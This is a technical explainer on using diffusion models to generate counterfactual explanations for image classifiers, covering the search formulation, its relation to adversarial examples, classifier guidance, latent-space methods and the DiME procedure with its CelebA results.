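# Diffusion models as generators of realistic counterfactual explanations

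## Counterfactual explanations and diffusion models: the background

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by showing a slightly different input for which the model decides differently. For example, suppose a neural network that sorts photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling" labels a photograph of a woman "smiling". The explanation is a second photograph, with the same woman, hair and light, that the network labels "not smiling". If the only visible difference is that her lips have closed and the corners of her mouth have come down, the mouth evidently matters to the decision. If her earrings have also disappeared, the network may rely on a correlation between earrings and smiles in its training photographs. Or the software that produced the second photograph may have failed to redraw the earrings, in which case their absence is not evidence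 about the network.

Since 2022 that software has often been a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step. *FiRe* (2026), a recent paper on explanations of this kind, describes diffusion-based methods as a major direction in the field and attributes this to the models' strength as a source of knowledge about images. That strength also creates a difficulty, because a generator that can draw a believable face can also add believable details that the classifier had no part in. For every edit, one therefore has to ask how much comes from the classifier and how much from the generator.

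Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) used the smile example as a test case in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. Their pictures came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling", "young" or "eyeglasses". They shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels, which with three colour channels still leaves 49,152 numbers that an explanation could change.

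### The search problem

Let f be the classifier under study, meaning the trained model whose decision needs explaining. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Let x be the original image, x′ the changed one and y′ the target class, here "not smiling". The search is then:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M

The function d measures how far the changed image is from the original. M is the data manifold, the small part of the input space near which real data lie. Almost every grid of 49,152 numbers looks like television static, and photographs of faces fill only a thin region of the space. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) write the problem in essentially this form in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*.

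Most of the formula goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who had loan applicants in mind rather than photographs. Their standard example is a person whom a bank refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. The applicant can use or contest that statement without understanding anything about the inside of the model. To find such statements automatically, they proposed to solve

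min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where λ sets how heavily a wrong output counts against a large change. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the output is close enough to y′. This is the machinery of ordinary training turned around, since the weights stay still and the input moves.

This version leaves out the manifold, and an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows the consequence. They trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from three variables: earlier grades, an entrance exam score, and race coded as 0 or 1. Then they searched for the nearest student with an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. They fixed this by forcing the variable to 0 and then to 1 and keeping the closer answer. That works for three variables, but nobody can write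 such a rule for every pixel of a face. They warned that for images, it is at least as important for x′ to be a "possible world" as to be close. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable on images until the space of natural images could be characterised. Training a generative model on many real photographs is one attempt to do this, and the trained model is a usable stand-in for M.

The better-known way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heat map over the original picture that marks the pixels that most influenced the decision. On the smiling face, it would probably highlight the mouth, but it would not show whether the classifier responds to the visible teeth, the curve of the lips or the lipstick. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smile classifier that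 fails on people in sunglasses. A saliency map marks the sunglasses, whereas a counterfactual shows the same face without them, now correctly classified. Bender and colleagues add that a counterfactual can show a change of colour or image quality, which a method that assigns importance to pixels may not be able to express. However, a counterfactual contains generated pixels, while a saliency map leaves the photograph unchanged.

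### Four aims, and the scores for them

Researchers usually want a counterfactual to have four properties. It should be valid, meaning that the classifier under study assigns it the target class. It should be close to the original, in pixels or in perceived content, and many lists add the related property of sparsity, meaning that only a few features change. It should be realistic, meaning that it lies near the data manifold. When a method returns several counterfactuals for one input, they should also be diverse. Wachter and colleagues point out that, in their setting, a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of the dependencies.

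These aims conflict. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, uses the example of a loan applicant called Alice, whom the bank describes by income, credit score, education and age. Suppose a master's degree would get her the loan. The closest counterfactual changes only her education. But a degree takes time to earn, so the realistic counterfactual also makes her a year or two older, which puts it further from the original Alice. Verma and colleagues draw this as two routes across the classifier's decision boundary, a short one that leaves the data manifold and a longer one that stays on it. The same conflict arises with faces. Moving only the lips changes fewer pixels than relaxing the cheeks and eyes as well, but it may produce an expression that no real face has.

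Closeness also conflicts with diversity. Counterfactuals that are all very close to the original cannot differ much from one another, and *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) concludes that no method can maximise both. The smallest change is also not always the one a person can learn from. If a classifier places a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint, scattered and unrelated pixel changes would be enough to change the classification, but Bender and colleagues would rather see a clear change to the mouth with everything else left intact.

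Four scores recur in the experiments:

- The flip rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier under study gives the result the target class. It measures validity.
- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, measures realism for a whole set of images at once. One passes the generated and the real images through a standard image network, summarises the features of each set by a mean m and a covariance matrix C, and computes ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½); researchers read a lower value as more realistic.
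- LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, is a distance between two images computed from a neural network's internal features, because plain pixel distance hardly registers a blur that any viewer notices. A low LPIPS between original and counterfactual means closeness, while Jeanneret and colleagues also compute it between several counterfactuals of the same face, where a high value means diversity.
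- MNAC, the mean number of attributes changed, relies on an oracle classifier, a separate network that labels the CelebA attributes in the original and in the counterfactual. The score is the average number of attributes on which its two sets of labels differ, and low values usually count as good, although a method can also earn one by missing a correlation that the classifier really uses.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

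Most of this work builds on the version of diffusion models from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists uses beyond images, including video, proteins, materials and weather forecasts.

It begins with a process that destroys images and involves no learning. At each step t the process shrinks the image a little and adds a little Gaussian noise of variance β_t. Many small Gaussian steps combine into one, so there is a formula that jumps from the clean image x_0 straight to any step:

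x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 for each pixel, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, let β rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and scaled pixel values to lie between −1 and 1. With those settings, a bright pixel of value 0.8 that happens to draw the noise value −0.5 fares as follows:

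| Step t | Weight on the image, √ᾱ_t | Weight on the noise, √(1 − ᾱ_t) | Noisy pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.49 |

The step number determines the noise level. At step 250, the image and the noise have about equal weight. At step 500, the noise outweighs the image by more than three to one, and at step 1,000 almost nothing of the photograph remains.

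The learning lies in the way back. A neural network, written ε_θ(x_t, t), receives a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise in it. To train it, one draws a photograph, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

which is just the squared error between true and predicted noise. Whoever added the noise knows the right answer, so the photographs need no labels. Ho and colleagues had derived a more elaborate loss from probability theory, with a different weight for each step, and found that dropping the weights gave better pictures: the FID on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, was 3.17 instead of 13.51. The simple loss puts relatively less emphasis on nearly clean images and more on the hard cases. And the hard cases are where a network can succeed only by capturing what faces generally look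 like, since little else distinguishes the face from the noise on top of it.

Once there is a prediction of the noise, one can rearrange the mixing formula to get a clean-image estimate, a prediction of the noise-free picture behind the noisy one:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

The estimate becomes less reliable as the noise level rises. Suppose the network predicts −0.4 for the pixel in the table, where the true noise was −0.5. The estimate is 0.77 at step 100, close to the true 0.8, but falls to 0.70 at step 250 and 0.46 at step 500. The same prediction error shifts the estimate about ten times as far at step 500 as at step 100, because the formula divides by the weight on the image, which shrinks with each step.

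The sampler therefore does not jump to the clean image in one go. It takes a small step from x_t to x_{t−1}:

x_{t−1} = (1/√(1 − β_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

In words, each step subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds fresh random noise z, whose size σ_t the designer fixes in advance. The last step adds no noise. At step 250, the amount subtracted is about one hundredth of the noise in the image. After each step, the network makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner image. A thousand such steps turn pure noise into a new face, and a second run gives a different face because of the fresh noise.

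The sampler can also start from an existing photograph, with noise added up to step 250, for example, and run the reverse steps from there. The result keeps much of the photograph's coarse layout, but the generator fills in the fine detail again. The more noise is added, the more the generator can redraw. The picture therefore changes even before a classifier is involved.

### Classifier guidance

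Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to guide a diffusion model's image generation. They wanted better images of a chosen class, such as corgis, and were not trying to explain anything. They wanted this even for diffusion models trained without class labels.

Their derivation starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of the next, slightly cleaner image, given the present one and the class y, is proportional to a product: the probability that the diffusion model gives that next image, times the probability p(y | next image) that a classifier gives the class. The diffusion model's part is a Gaussian with some mean μ and variance Σ, namely the reverse step described above. The classifier's part has no such convenient form, so Dhariwal and Nichol replace its logarithm by a straight line near μ, with slope g. This is reasonable when the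 steps are small, because the classifier's output then barely bends within the range of one step. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a straight line is the same Gaussian in a new place, and the guided step becomes

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s · Σ · g, Σ), with g = ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The sampler first shifts the mean in the direction that makes the class more probable, then samples as usual. The guidance scale s is an extra factor that does not follow from the derivation.

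Scaling up the classifier's gradient turned out to be necessary. With s = 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50 per cent for the desired class, but they did not visibly show that class. With s = 10 the probability rose to nearly 100 per cent, and images generated for the corgi class were recognisable as corgis. For the model without labels, the FID was 26.2 with no guidance, 33.0 at scale 1 and 12.0 at scale 10, so weak guidance was worse than none. Multiplying the gradient by s amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If one candidate image has a class probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, the ratio between them is 1.5 at scale 1 and about 58 at scale 10.

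A higher guidance scale reduces the variety of the generated images. Between scales 1 and 10, precision (the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones) fell from 0.65 to 0.44. This loss of variety works directly against diversity, which is one of the aims of counterfactual explanations.

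There is a second way to write guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol use for samplers that add no fresh noise. The network's noise prediction, divided by −√(1 − ᾱ_t), approximates the gradient of log p(x_t), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more typical of the training data. With the scale included, guidance follows the sum

∇ log p(x_t) + s · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The generator contributes the gradient on the left, and the classifier contributes the one on the right. A finished edit can't be split into these two contributions in the same way, at least not by simple subtraction, because after a single step both gradients depend on an image that both have already changed. For example, a small change from the classifier at a high noise level may lead the generator to generate a quite different face.

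The 50 per cent result at scale 1 is also a warning, because it shows that a classifier can give substantial probability to a class that a person cannot see in the picture. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack, which changes the input to confuse the classifier. The paper instead drops the classifier and combines two diffusion model predictions, one made with the class label and one without. This is attractive for making pictures, but it means that sampling no longer uses the classifier whose decision is to be explained.

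Standard guidance also requires a classifier whose gradient is informative on noisy images, which matters little for image generation but a great deal for explanation. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier for this purpose on ImageNet pictures, noised in the same way as those for the diffusion model. *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the method with a classifier trained beforehand on noised inputs. But a smile detector or a hospital's X-ray classifier has normally learned from clean images only. At step 250, its input would contain about as much noise as original image, and there is no reason to expect a useful gradient from it. Retraining the classifier on noisy images would produce a different model, and an explanation of that model's decisions might not hold for the original.

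## Why a classifier's own gradient does not give a realistic picture

The classifier's gradient causes trouble on clean photographs too. Take the smiling woman again, and the simplest search possible, which nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the probability of the target class and then repeats:

x ← x + η · ∇f_t(x)

Here f_t is the probability that the classifier gives to "not smiling", and η is the step size. The search stops when f_t passes a chosen threshold, which will probably happen with the woman still smiling. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) shows such a result for a hair-colour classifier. After the search, the classifier confidently labels a CelebA portrait "blond" although the hair looks the same, and the difference between the two pictures resembles unstructured noise. Such an image is an adversarial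 example, an input altered to flip the classifier's answer without changing the content a person sees.

### One search with two names

Wachter and colleagues were aware of the problem, and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are when the classifier's score is locally linear, f(x) = w·x + b. The smallest change that brings the score to a target value s* is then

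δ = ((s* − f(x)) / ‖w‖²) · w

Wachter and colleagues' search method returns exactly this change for one setting of its trade-off parameter. Two standard attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, also return it with matching settings. For other settings the results differ, but Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper limit on the difference, which shrinks as the input approaches the decision boundary.

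The same computation can produce a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial attack. Wachter and colleagues distinguish the two on the grounds that attacks use an unsuitable distance, which favours tiny changes to many variables, and that adversarial images are not "possible worlds". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both reasons. They note that some attacks are as sparse as possible, changing only one pixel, and still cause most of the tested images to be misclassified. Adversarial images also keep working after they are printed and photographed, so they can occur in the world. Browne and Swift argue instead that the difference lies in what the inputs mean, since an applicant understands a change in income but a change in one pixel value means nothing to anyone.

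Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that the distance is not what separates the two, but he doubts that the meaning of the inputs does either. Researchers have built adversarial examples for loan data as well, by altering entries that an expert considers irrelevant. His own proposal starts from the set of alternatives to x, which are all inputs x′ that receive a different answer from the classifier. He then defines:

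- a counterfactual as an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x;
- an adversarial as an alternative within some distance ε of x that the classifier gets wrong, judged by the true label of x′.

He argues for the condition about the true label with a thought experiment about a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. Starting from a 3, the search can still find the most similar 9, which is a good counterfactual. But this classifier has no adversarial examples, so counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same concept.

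Freiesleben gives less weight to the condition about distance, but it bears directly on generated pictures. An attacker can use any misclassified input that is close enough, whereas an explanation that is not as close as possible may include changes that did not affect the classification. Freiesleben imagines a rejected loan applicant who is shown an alternative in which her gender is changed to male along with the feature that mattered. She would think gender was a cause of the decision even if the model does not use it. A generator that removes the smiling woman's earrings similarly creates the false impression that they affected the classification.

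These definitions do not give a program a way to avoid adversarial examples, because the search formula does not include the true label of x′. A single image can also satisfy both definitions. The image of the smiling woman with invisible noise added may be the nearest input that gets a different answer from the classifier, and that answer is wrong. Freiesleben thinks this usually happens with images. Real photographs are so sparse in the input space, and those of different classes are so far apart, that the nearest input with a different answer is likely to be one for which the training data gave the classifier no guidance.

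### How tiny changes add up

The standard account of why so little noise is enough comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Start with a linear score w·x over n inputs, and let m be the average size of a weight. Now change each input by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these changes raises the score, and the total rise is

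ε · m · n

No input moves by more than ε, however large n is. For the face pictures in CelebA, n is 49,152. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which was the smallest step of an 8-bit image in the network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. The score then rises by about 3.4, enough to raise a probability from 15 to 85 per cent in a logistic model.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01, the typical change is ε · m · √n, or about 0.016, which is some 220 times smaller than the change from following the gradient. A classifier can therefore give the same answer despite the grain of a cheap camera, but a different one when a change of the same strength follows the gradient.

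Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks are close enough to linear for the argument to carry over. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, and ε = 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time. Their test on a plain logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s is more telling for explanation. The model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25, on pixels between 0 and 1. The method is exact for this model, so it found the most damaging change of that size, and anyone can inspect all of the weights. Even so, the pattern of changes does not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

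Near-linearity is a doubtful explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output was less linear in the direction from an input to its adversarial version than in random directions. Tanay and Griffin had already disputed the explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). In Freiesleben's summary of their view, adversarial examples lie slightly outside the real data, near a decision boundary that has tilted towards them. Dombrowski and colleagues give a related explanation. A classifier is trained only on inputs from the data manifold, so training does not determine how its output should change in directions that leave the manifold, as almost all directions do.

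*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the dimension of the set of natural images in each class with that of the set of all inputs a network assigns to the class. For a network with 94.78 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and zero accuracy under adversarial attack, the natural images had a dimension of about 10 by one measure, while the inputs the network assigned to the class had a vastly higher one. A search that starts from a photograph of another class can therefore reach the target class in a great many ways, very few of which lead to a photograph.

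Some of this noise is informative, however. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed every CIFAR-10 training image imperceptibly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes, and classifiers use it. Not all adversarial examples rely on such patterns, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classes those that do not as "adversarial bugs". Still, a realistic counterfactual leaves out some patterns that the classifier responds to, and whether an explanation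 should show them is a separate question.

### Two measures of distance

An example with only two features shows where the search goes wrong and what could put it right. Let the score be

s = x₁ + 10 · x₂

with a decision boundary at s = 0. In real data, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ one of 0.01. One might think of x₁ as the shape of the mouth and x₂ as a faint texture that hardly differs between photographs. The input is (1, 0), so its score is 1, and the search has to remove that 1.

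The weights are (1, 10), so ‖w‖² is 101, and the formula above gives the smallest Euclidean change as −(1, 10)/101, or about (−0.010, −0.099). Nearly all of the change is in x₂, because its weight is ten times that of x₁. But a change of 0.099 is 9.9 standard deviations of x₂, which moves x₂ to a value that no real input has.

Now measure each feature's change in units of its own standard deviation and minimise that distance instead. With Σ for the matrix that has the variances 1 and 0.0001 on its diagonal, the solution is

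δ = −s · Σw / (w·Σw) = −(1, 0.001)/1.01

or about (−0.990, −0.001). Almost the whole change now falls on x₁.

| Distance minimised | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Euclidean length | Length in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −0.010 | −0.099 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| In units of the data's spread | −0.990 | −0.001 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

Both changes bring the score to exactly 0, and each is about ten times as long as necessary by the other's measure. The Euclidean change correctly reflects that the function reacts ten times as strongly to a unit of x₂ as to a unit of x₁, but it also suggests that the decision depends mainly on x₂. Across real inputs, x₂ typically moves the score by only 0.1, while x₁ moves it by 1, so the change measured in units of spread better explains why real inputs get different scores.

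Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two Gaussian classes: a classifier is vulnerable exactly to the extent that Euclidean distance differs from the distance implied by the data's spread. The variances of two features are easy to write down, but a face picture has 49,152 colour values whose spread also depends on the starting face, so a generative model has to supply it.

It can do this through its codes. Suppose that a generator g turns a code z into an input, and that the codes follow a standard normal distribution, with a spread of 1 in every direction. In the example, g would be x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.01 · z₂. A step of a given length in code space can then move x₁ a hundred times as far as x₂. If one follows the classifier's gradient in code space, the input moves along

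J Jᵀ ∇f

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. In the example J Jᵀ is simply Σ, so the smallest change to the code is the smallest change in units of the data's spread.

A diffusion model can provide the same matrix without such codes. In *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024) add noise to the image several times and use the diffusion model to estimate a clean image from each noisy copy. They treat these estimates as realistic neighbours of the original image and use their covariance in place of J Jᵀ. They prove that, where the manifold is locally flat and the neighbours lie on it, multiplying the gradient by this covariance stretches it along the manifold and shrinks it in directions that lead off the manifold.

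### Robust classifiers

Before diffusion models, one way around this problem was to train a classifier to be robust to small changes in its input. Each training step looks for the small change that raises the error most, then trains the classifier on the changed input. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* that following the gradient of a robust classifier's class scores produces recognisable pictures. With one classifier per dataset and no generator, they created images, filled in missing regions, sharpened blurred pictures and turned images of one kind into another. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes that the same procedure with an ordinary classifier gives imperceptible and meaningless changes.

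The two-feature example shows why. The score s = x₁ + 10 · x₂ is the best one for separating two Gaussian classes centred on (1, 0.001) and (−1, −0.001), with the spreads given above. Ilyas and colleagues show that robust training leaves the centres alone but acts as if each feature's variance v were

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the attacks used in training get stronger. For λ = 10, the weight on x₂ drops from 10 to about 0.01, while the weight on x₁ only drops from 1 to 0.84. The smallest Euclidean change from (1, 0) is now (−1.000, −0.012), so the plain gradient has become readable. But it has become readable because the classifier is a different one, which has almost stopped using x₂.

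*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method by Boreiko and others that uses this property to generate counterfactuals. It maximises the probability of the target class within a fixed distance of the original, measured by the l1.5 norm, (Σ|δᵢ|^1.5)^(1/1.5). Compared with Euclidean distance, this norm biases the search towards fewer, larger changes. Changing one pixel by 1 has the same Euclidean length as changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each, but in the l1.5 norm the scattered change is 2.2 times as long.

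Counterfactuals made with a robust classifier alone have the advantage that every changed pixel comes from the classifier and the distance limit, not from a generator. However, the classifier must also supply all of the realism, and Augustin and colleagues report that this can lead to artefacts. The greater restriction is that the method explains only robust models, which are less accurate than the best ordinary ones. A hospital that wants to understand the X-ray classifier it already uses learns little from an explanation of a robust replacement. Augustin and colleagues keep the ordinary classifier and use a robust one only to clean up its gradient, by a step called cone projection.

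### Searching in a generator's codes

The alternative was to leave the classifier unchanged and search a generator's codes. Dombrowski and colleagues use a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives each image exactly one code and can recover the image exactly from it. They encode the photograph, follow the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code, and decode the result once the classifier assigns the target class a high enough probability. They prove that the result stays on the data manifold if the flow is well trained.

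Dombrowski and colleagues also have direct evidence that pixel distance and distance between codes differ on real faces. Originals, adversarial examples and counterfactuals from the flow were indistinguishable in their pixel distance to the training images, but the adversarial examples were clearly further away when distance was measured between codes. The nearest neighbours of the counterfactuals mostly belonged to the target class, unlike those of the adversarial examples. Exact invertibility is hard to maintain for very large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues also offer approximate versions that scale better but can lose information.

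Searching a generator's code space does not by itself keep the search on the data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) finds that plain gradient steps can stray into regions without data, for example where the data surround a hole. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that counterfactual methods remain similar to adversarial attacks in this setting, because a method and an attack that both search the codes of the same generator have the same objective.

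Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, learn to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. StylEx, a method built on the GAN StyleGAN2, finds and manipulates the attributes that affect a classifier's decision. Augustin and colleagues call its results impressive for small sets of similar classes, such as bird species, but object that it requires retraining the GAN for every classifier and that nobody had shown it to work on ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes. They also object to a method that uses a GAN trained with class labels, because such a generator has already learned what the target class looks like, and the features it draws may come from that training rather than from the classifier.

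Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, avoid the retraining by using a finished GAN. They train only a small additional network, which predicts how to shift a latent code so that a named attribute changes, and then observe how the classifier's output changes. This takes less computation, but it can test only attributes that someone has labeled. It would not reveal that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, for example, unless hospital tags had been labeled.

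Autoencoders were the other common choice. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from that code. Alipour and colleagues note that it tends to lose detail when the images are complex. DiVE, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, searches such codes for several different counterfactuals at once. The DiVE paper did not report a flip rate, the share of counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision. Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed the counterfactuals for "smile" and found a flip rate of only 44.6 per cent.

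With 100 optimisation steps, the flip rate rose to 92.0 per cent, but two other scores were worse than in the original publication. The FID was 36.8 instead of 29.4, and a face-recognition network matched 73.4 per cent of the results to the person in the original photograph, down from 97.3 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the better ones come from Rodríguez and colleagues' own run, but they suggest that DiVE's good scores depended partly on limited optimisation. xGEM+, a version of an older method that also searches a generator's codes, had an FID of 66.9.

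Jeanneret and colleagues blame the compression. A short code can store what faces have in common but not what is unusual about one photograph, and the decoder cannot restore what the code leaves out. Their own diffusion method reached an FID of 3.17 on the same task. They attribute this both to the quality of diffusion models as generators and to starting from a partly noised photograph, so that the generator does not have to rebuild the whole face from a code.

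## Steering the denoising with a classifier that has never seen noise

Starting from a partly noised photograph preserves much of the face, but it also means that every guided step takes place on a noisy image. Guidance needs the gradient of log p(y′ | x_t), where x_t is the image at step t, and the classifier under study learned only from clean photographs. On paper, one can work out what a noise-trained classifier ought to answer without training one. The class of a picture depends on the photograph and not on noise that somebody adds later, so

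p(y′ | x_t) = E[ p(y′ | x_0) | x_t ]

The right-hand side averages the classifier's output over all the clean photographs x_0 that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. Suppose the noise hides a woman's mouth, and the clean photograph is equally likely to show closed lips or a grin. The classifier gives "not smiling" a probability of 0.98 for the face with closed lips and 0.12 for the one with a grin. The correct probability for the noisy image is then the average, 0.55.

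For a real face, the average covers an enormous number of images. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) calls such an average intractable. Diffusion-based counterfactual methods therefore replace it with the classifier's output for one clean image. They differ in how they get that image and how they propagate the gradient from it back to the noisy image.

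Training a second classifier on noisy images would not fully solve the problem, even for someone willing to explain that classifier instead of the original. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) gives an example of a classifier with small error whose gradients point in badly wrong directions. Low error guarantees good gradients only if the classifier is also smooth. Training on noisy images still seems to help. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) compares images made from classifier gradients alone, with no diffusion model, and concludes that ordinary classifiers are more prone to adversarial gradients than classifiers trained on noisy images.

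### DiME: denoise fully, then ask the classifier

Jeanneret and colleagues call their method DiME. They trained a diffusion model on CelebA without labels, using 500 noise steps, and thinned these to 200 for generating counterfactuals. The procedure is as follows:

1. Mix the photograph x with noise up to step 60 of the 200.
2. Compute a loss on the current clean image, and take the gradient of the loss. In the first round, the clean image is the photograph itself.
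3. Multiply this gradient by 1/√ᾱ_t to turn it into a gradient at the noisy image.
4. Take one denoising step, with the mean shifted against the gradient.
5. From the slightly cleaner image, run all the remaining denoising steps without guidance. This gives a new clean image, which serves only to compute the next gradient.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

If the classifier does not assign the target class to the result, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the class. Writing x̃ for the current clean image, the loss is

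L = λ_c · L_class(x̃) + λ_p · L_perc(x̃, x) + η · ‖x_t − x‖₁

L_class is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the target class, before conversion to a probability. L_perc compares the features that VGG19, a standard image network, computes for x̃ and x. The last term is a small penalty on pixel differences. Jeanneret and colleagues set λ_p to 30 and η to 0.05, and they try 8, 10 and 15 in turn for λ_c. If none of these changes the classifier's prediction to the target class, they count the attempt as a failure.

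Multiplying by 1/√ᾱ_t is a shortcut. The clean image x̃ comes from as many as 59 successive passes through the denoising network, and the exact derivative would require keeping all of them in memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead treat x̃ as if it came from the mixing formula, solved for the clean image. If the noise ε in that formula stays fixed, the derivative of x̃ with respect to x_t is 1/√ᾱ_t. They justify this by noting that training fits the reverse process to the forward one. But ε depends on x_t, because the network would remove different noise from a different noisy image. The factor is also the same for every pixel, so it changes the length of the classifier's gradient but not its direction. Any adversarial noise in the gradient goes into x_t in full, and only the later denoising steps can remove it.

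Most of the computation comes from the nested denoising runs. The 60 guided steps each call the network once, and the runs between them add 59, 58, 57 and so on down to zero further calls, for a total of 1,830. Jeanneret and colleagues put the figure at about 1,800 per explanation and regard it as one of the method's main limitations. A face that needs all three class weights requires going through the whole process three times.

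Each nested run uses new random noise, so x̃ is one random draw from the clean images that could have produced x_t. In the hidden-mouth example, the classifier would return either 0.98 or 0.12, and only the average over many draws would be 0.55. Jeanneret and colleagues use a single draw per step because more would take too much computation. They argue that the errors partly cancel over successive steps. Their plots of the target probability during generation give this some support. The probability rises on average, but erratically, and settles only at about step 20.

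### What the starting noise level controls

If the noise follows the schedule of Ho and colleagues, step 60 of 200 corresponds to step 300 of 1,000, where the photograph has a weight of 0.63 and the noise a weight of 0.78. The pose, the outline of the hair and the large areas of colour survive this much noise, but the generator has to redraw small details. Jeanneret and colleagues observe that DiME slightly alters pendants and does not reproduce the exact shape of hands. If an earring changes shape in such a counterfactual, the change may therefore come from the starting level and not from the classifier.

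They varied the starting step on a small set of faces:

| Starting step | Flip rate | FID | Average pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 20.19 | 0.0406 |
| 60 | 97.9% | 20.94 | 0.0430 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 23.21 | 0.0479 |

More noise allows more guided steps and gives the generator more freedom, so more of the classifier's predictions flip. It also moves the result further from the original and makes it less realistic. The FID values are much higher than the 3.17 for the full experiment because FID rises when there are few images, so they are comparable only within the table.

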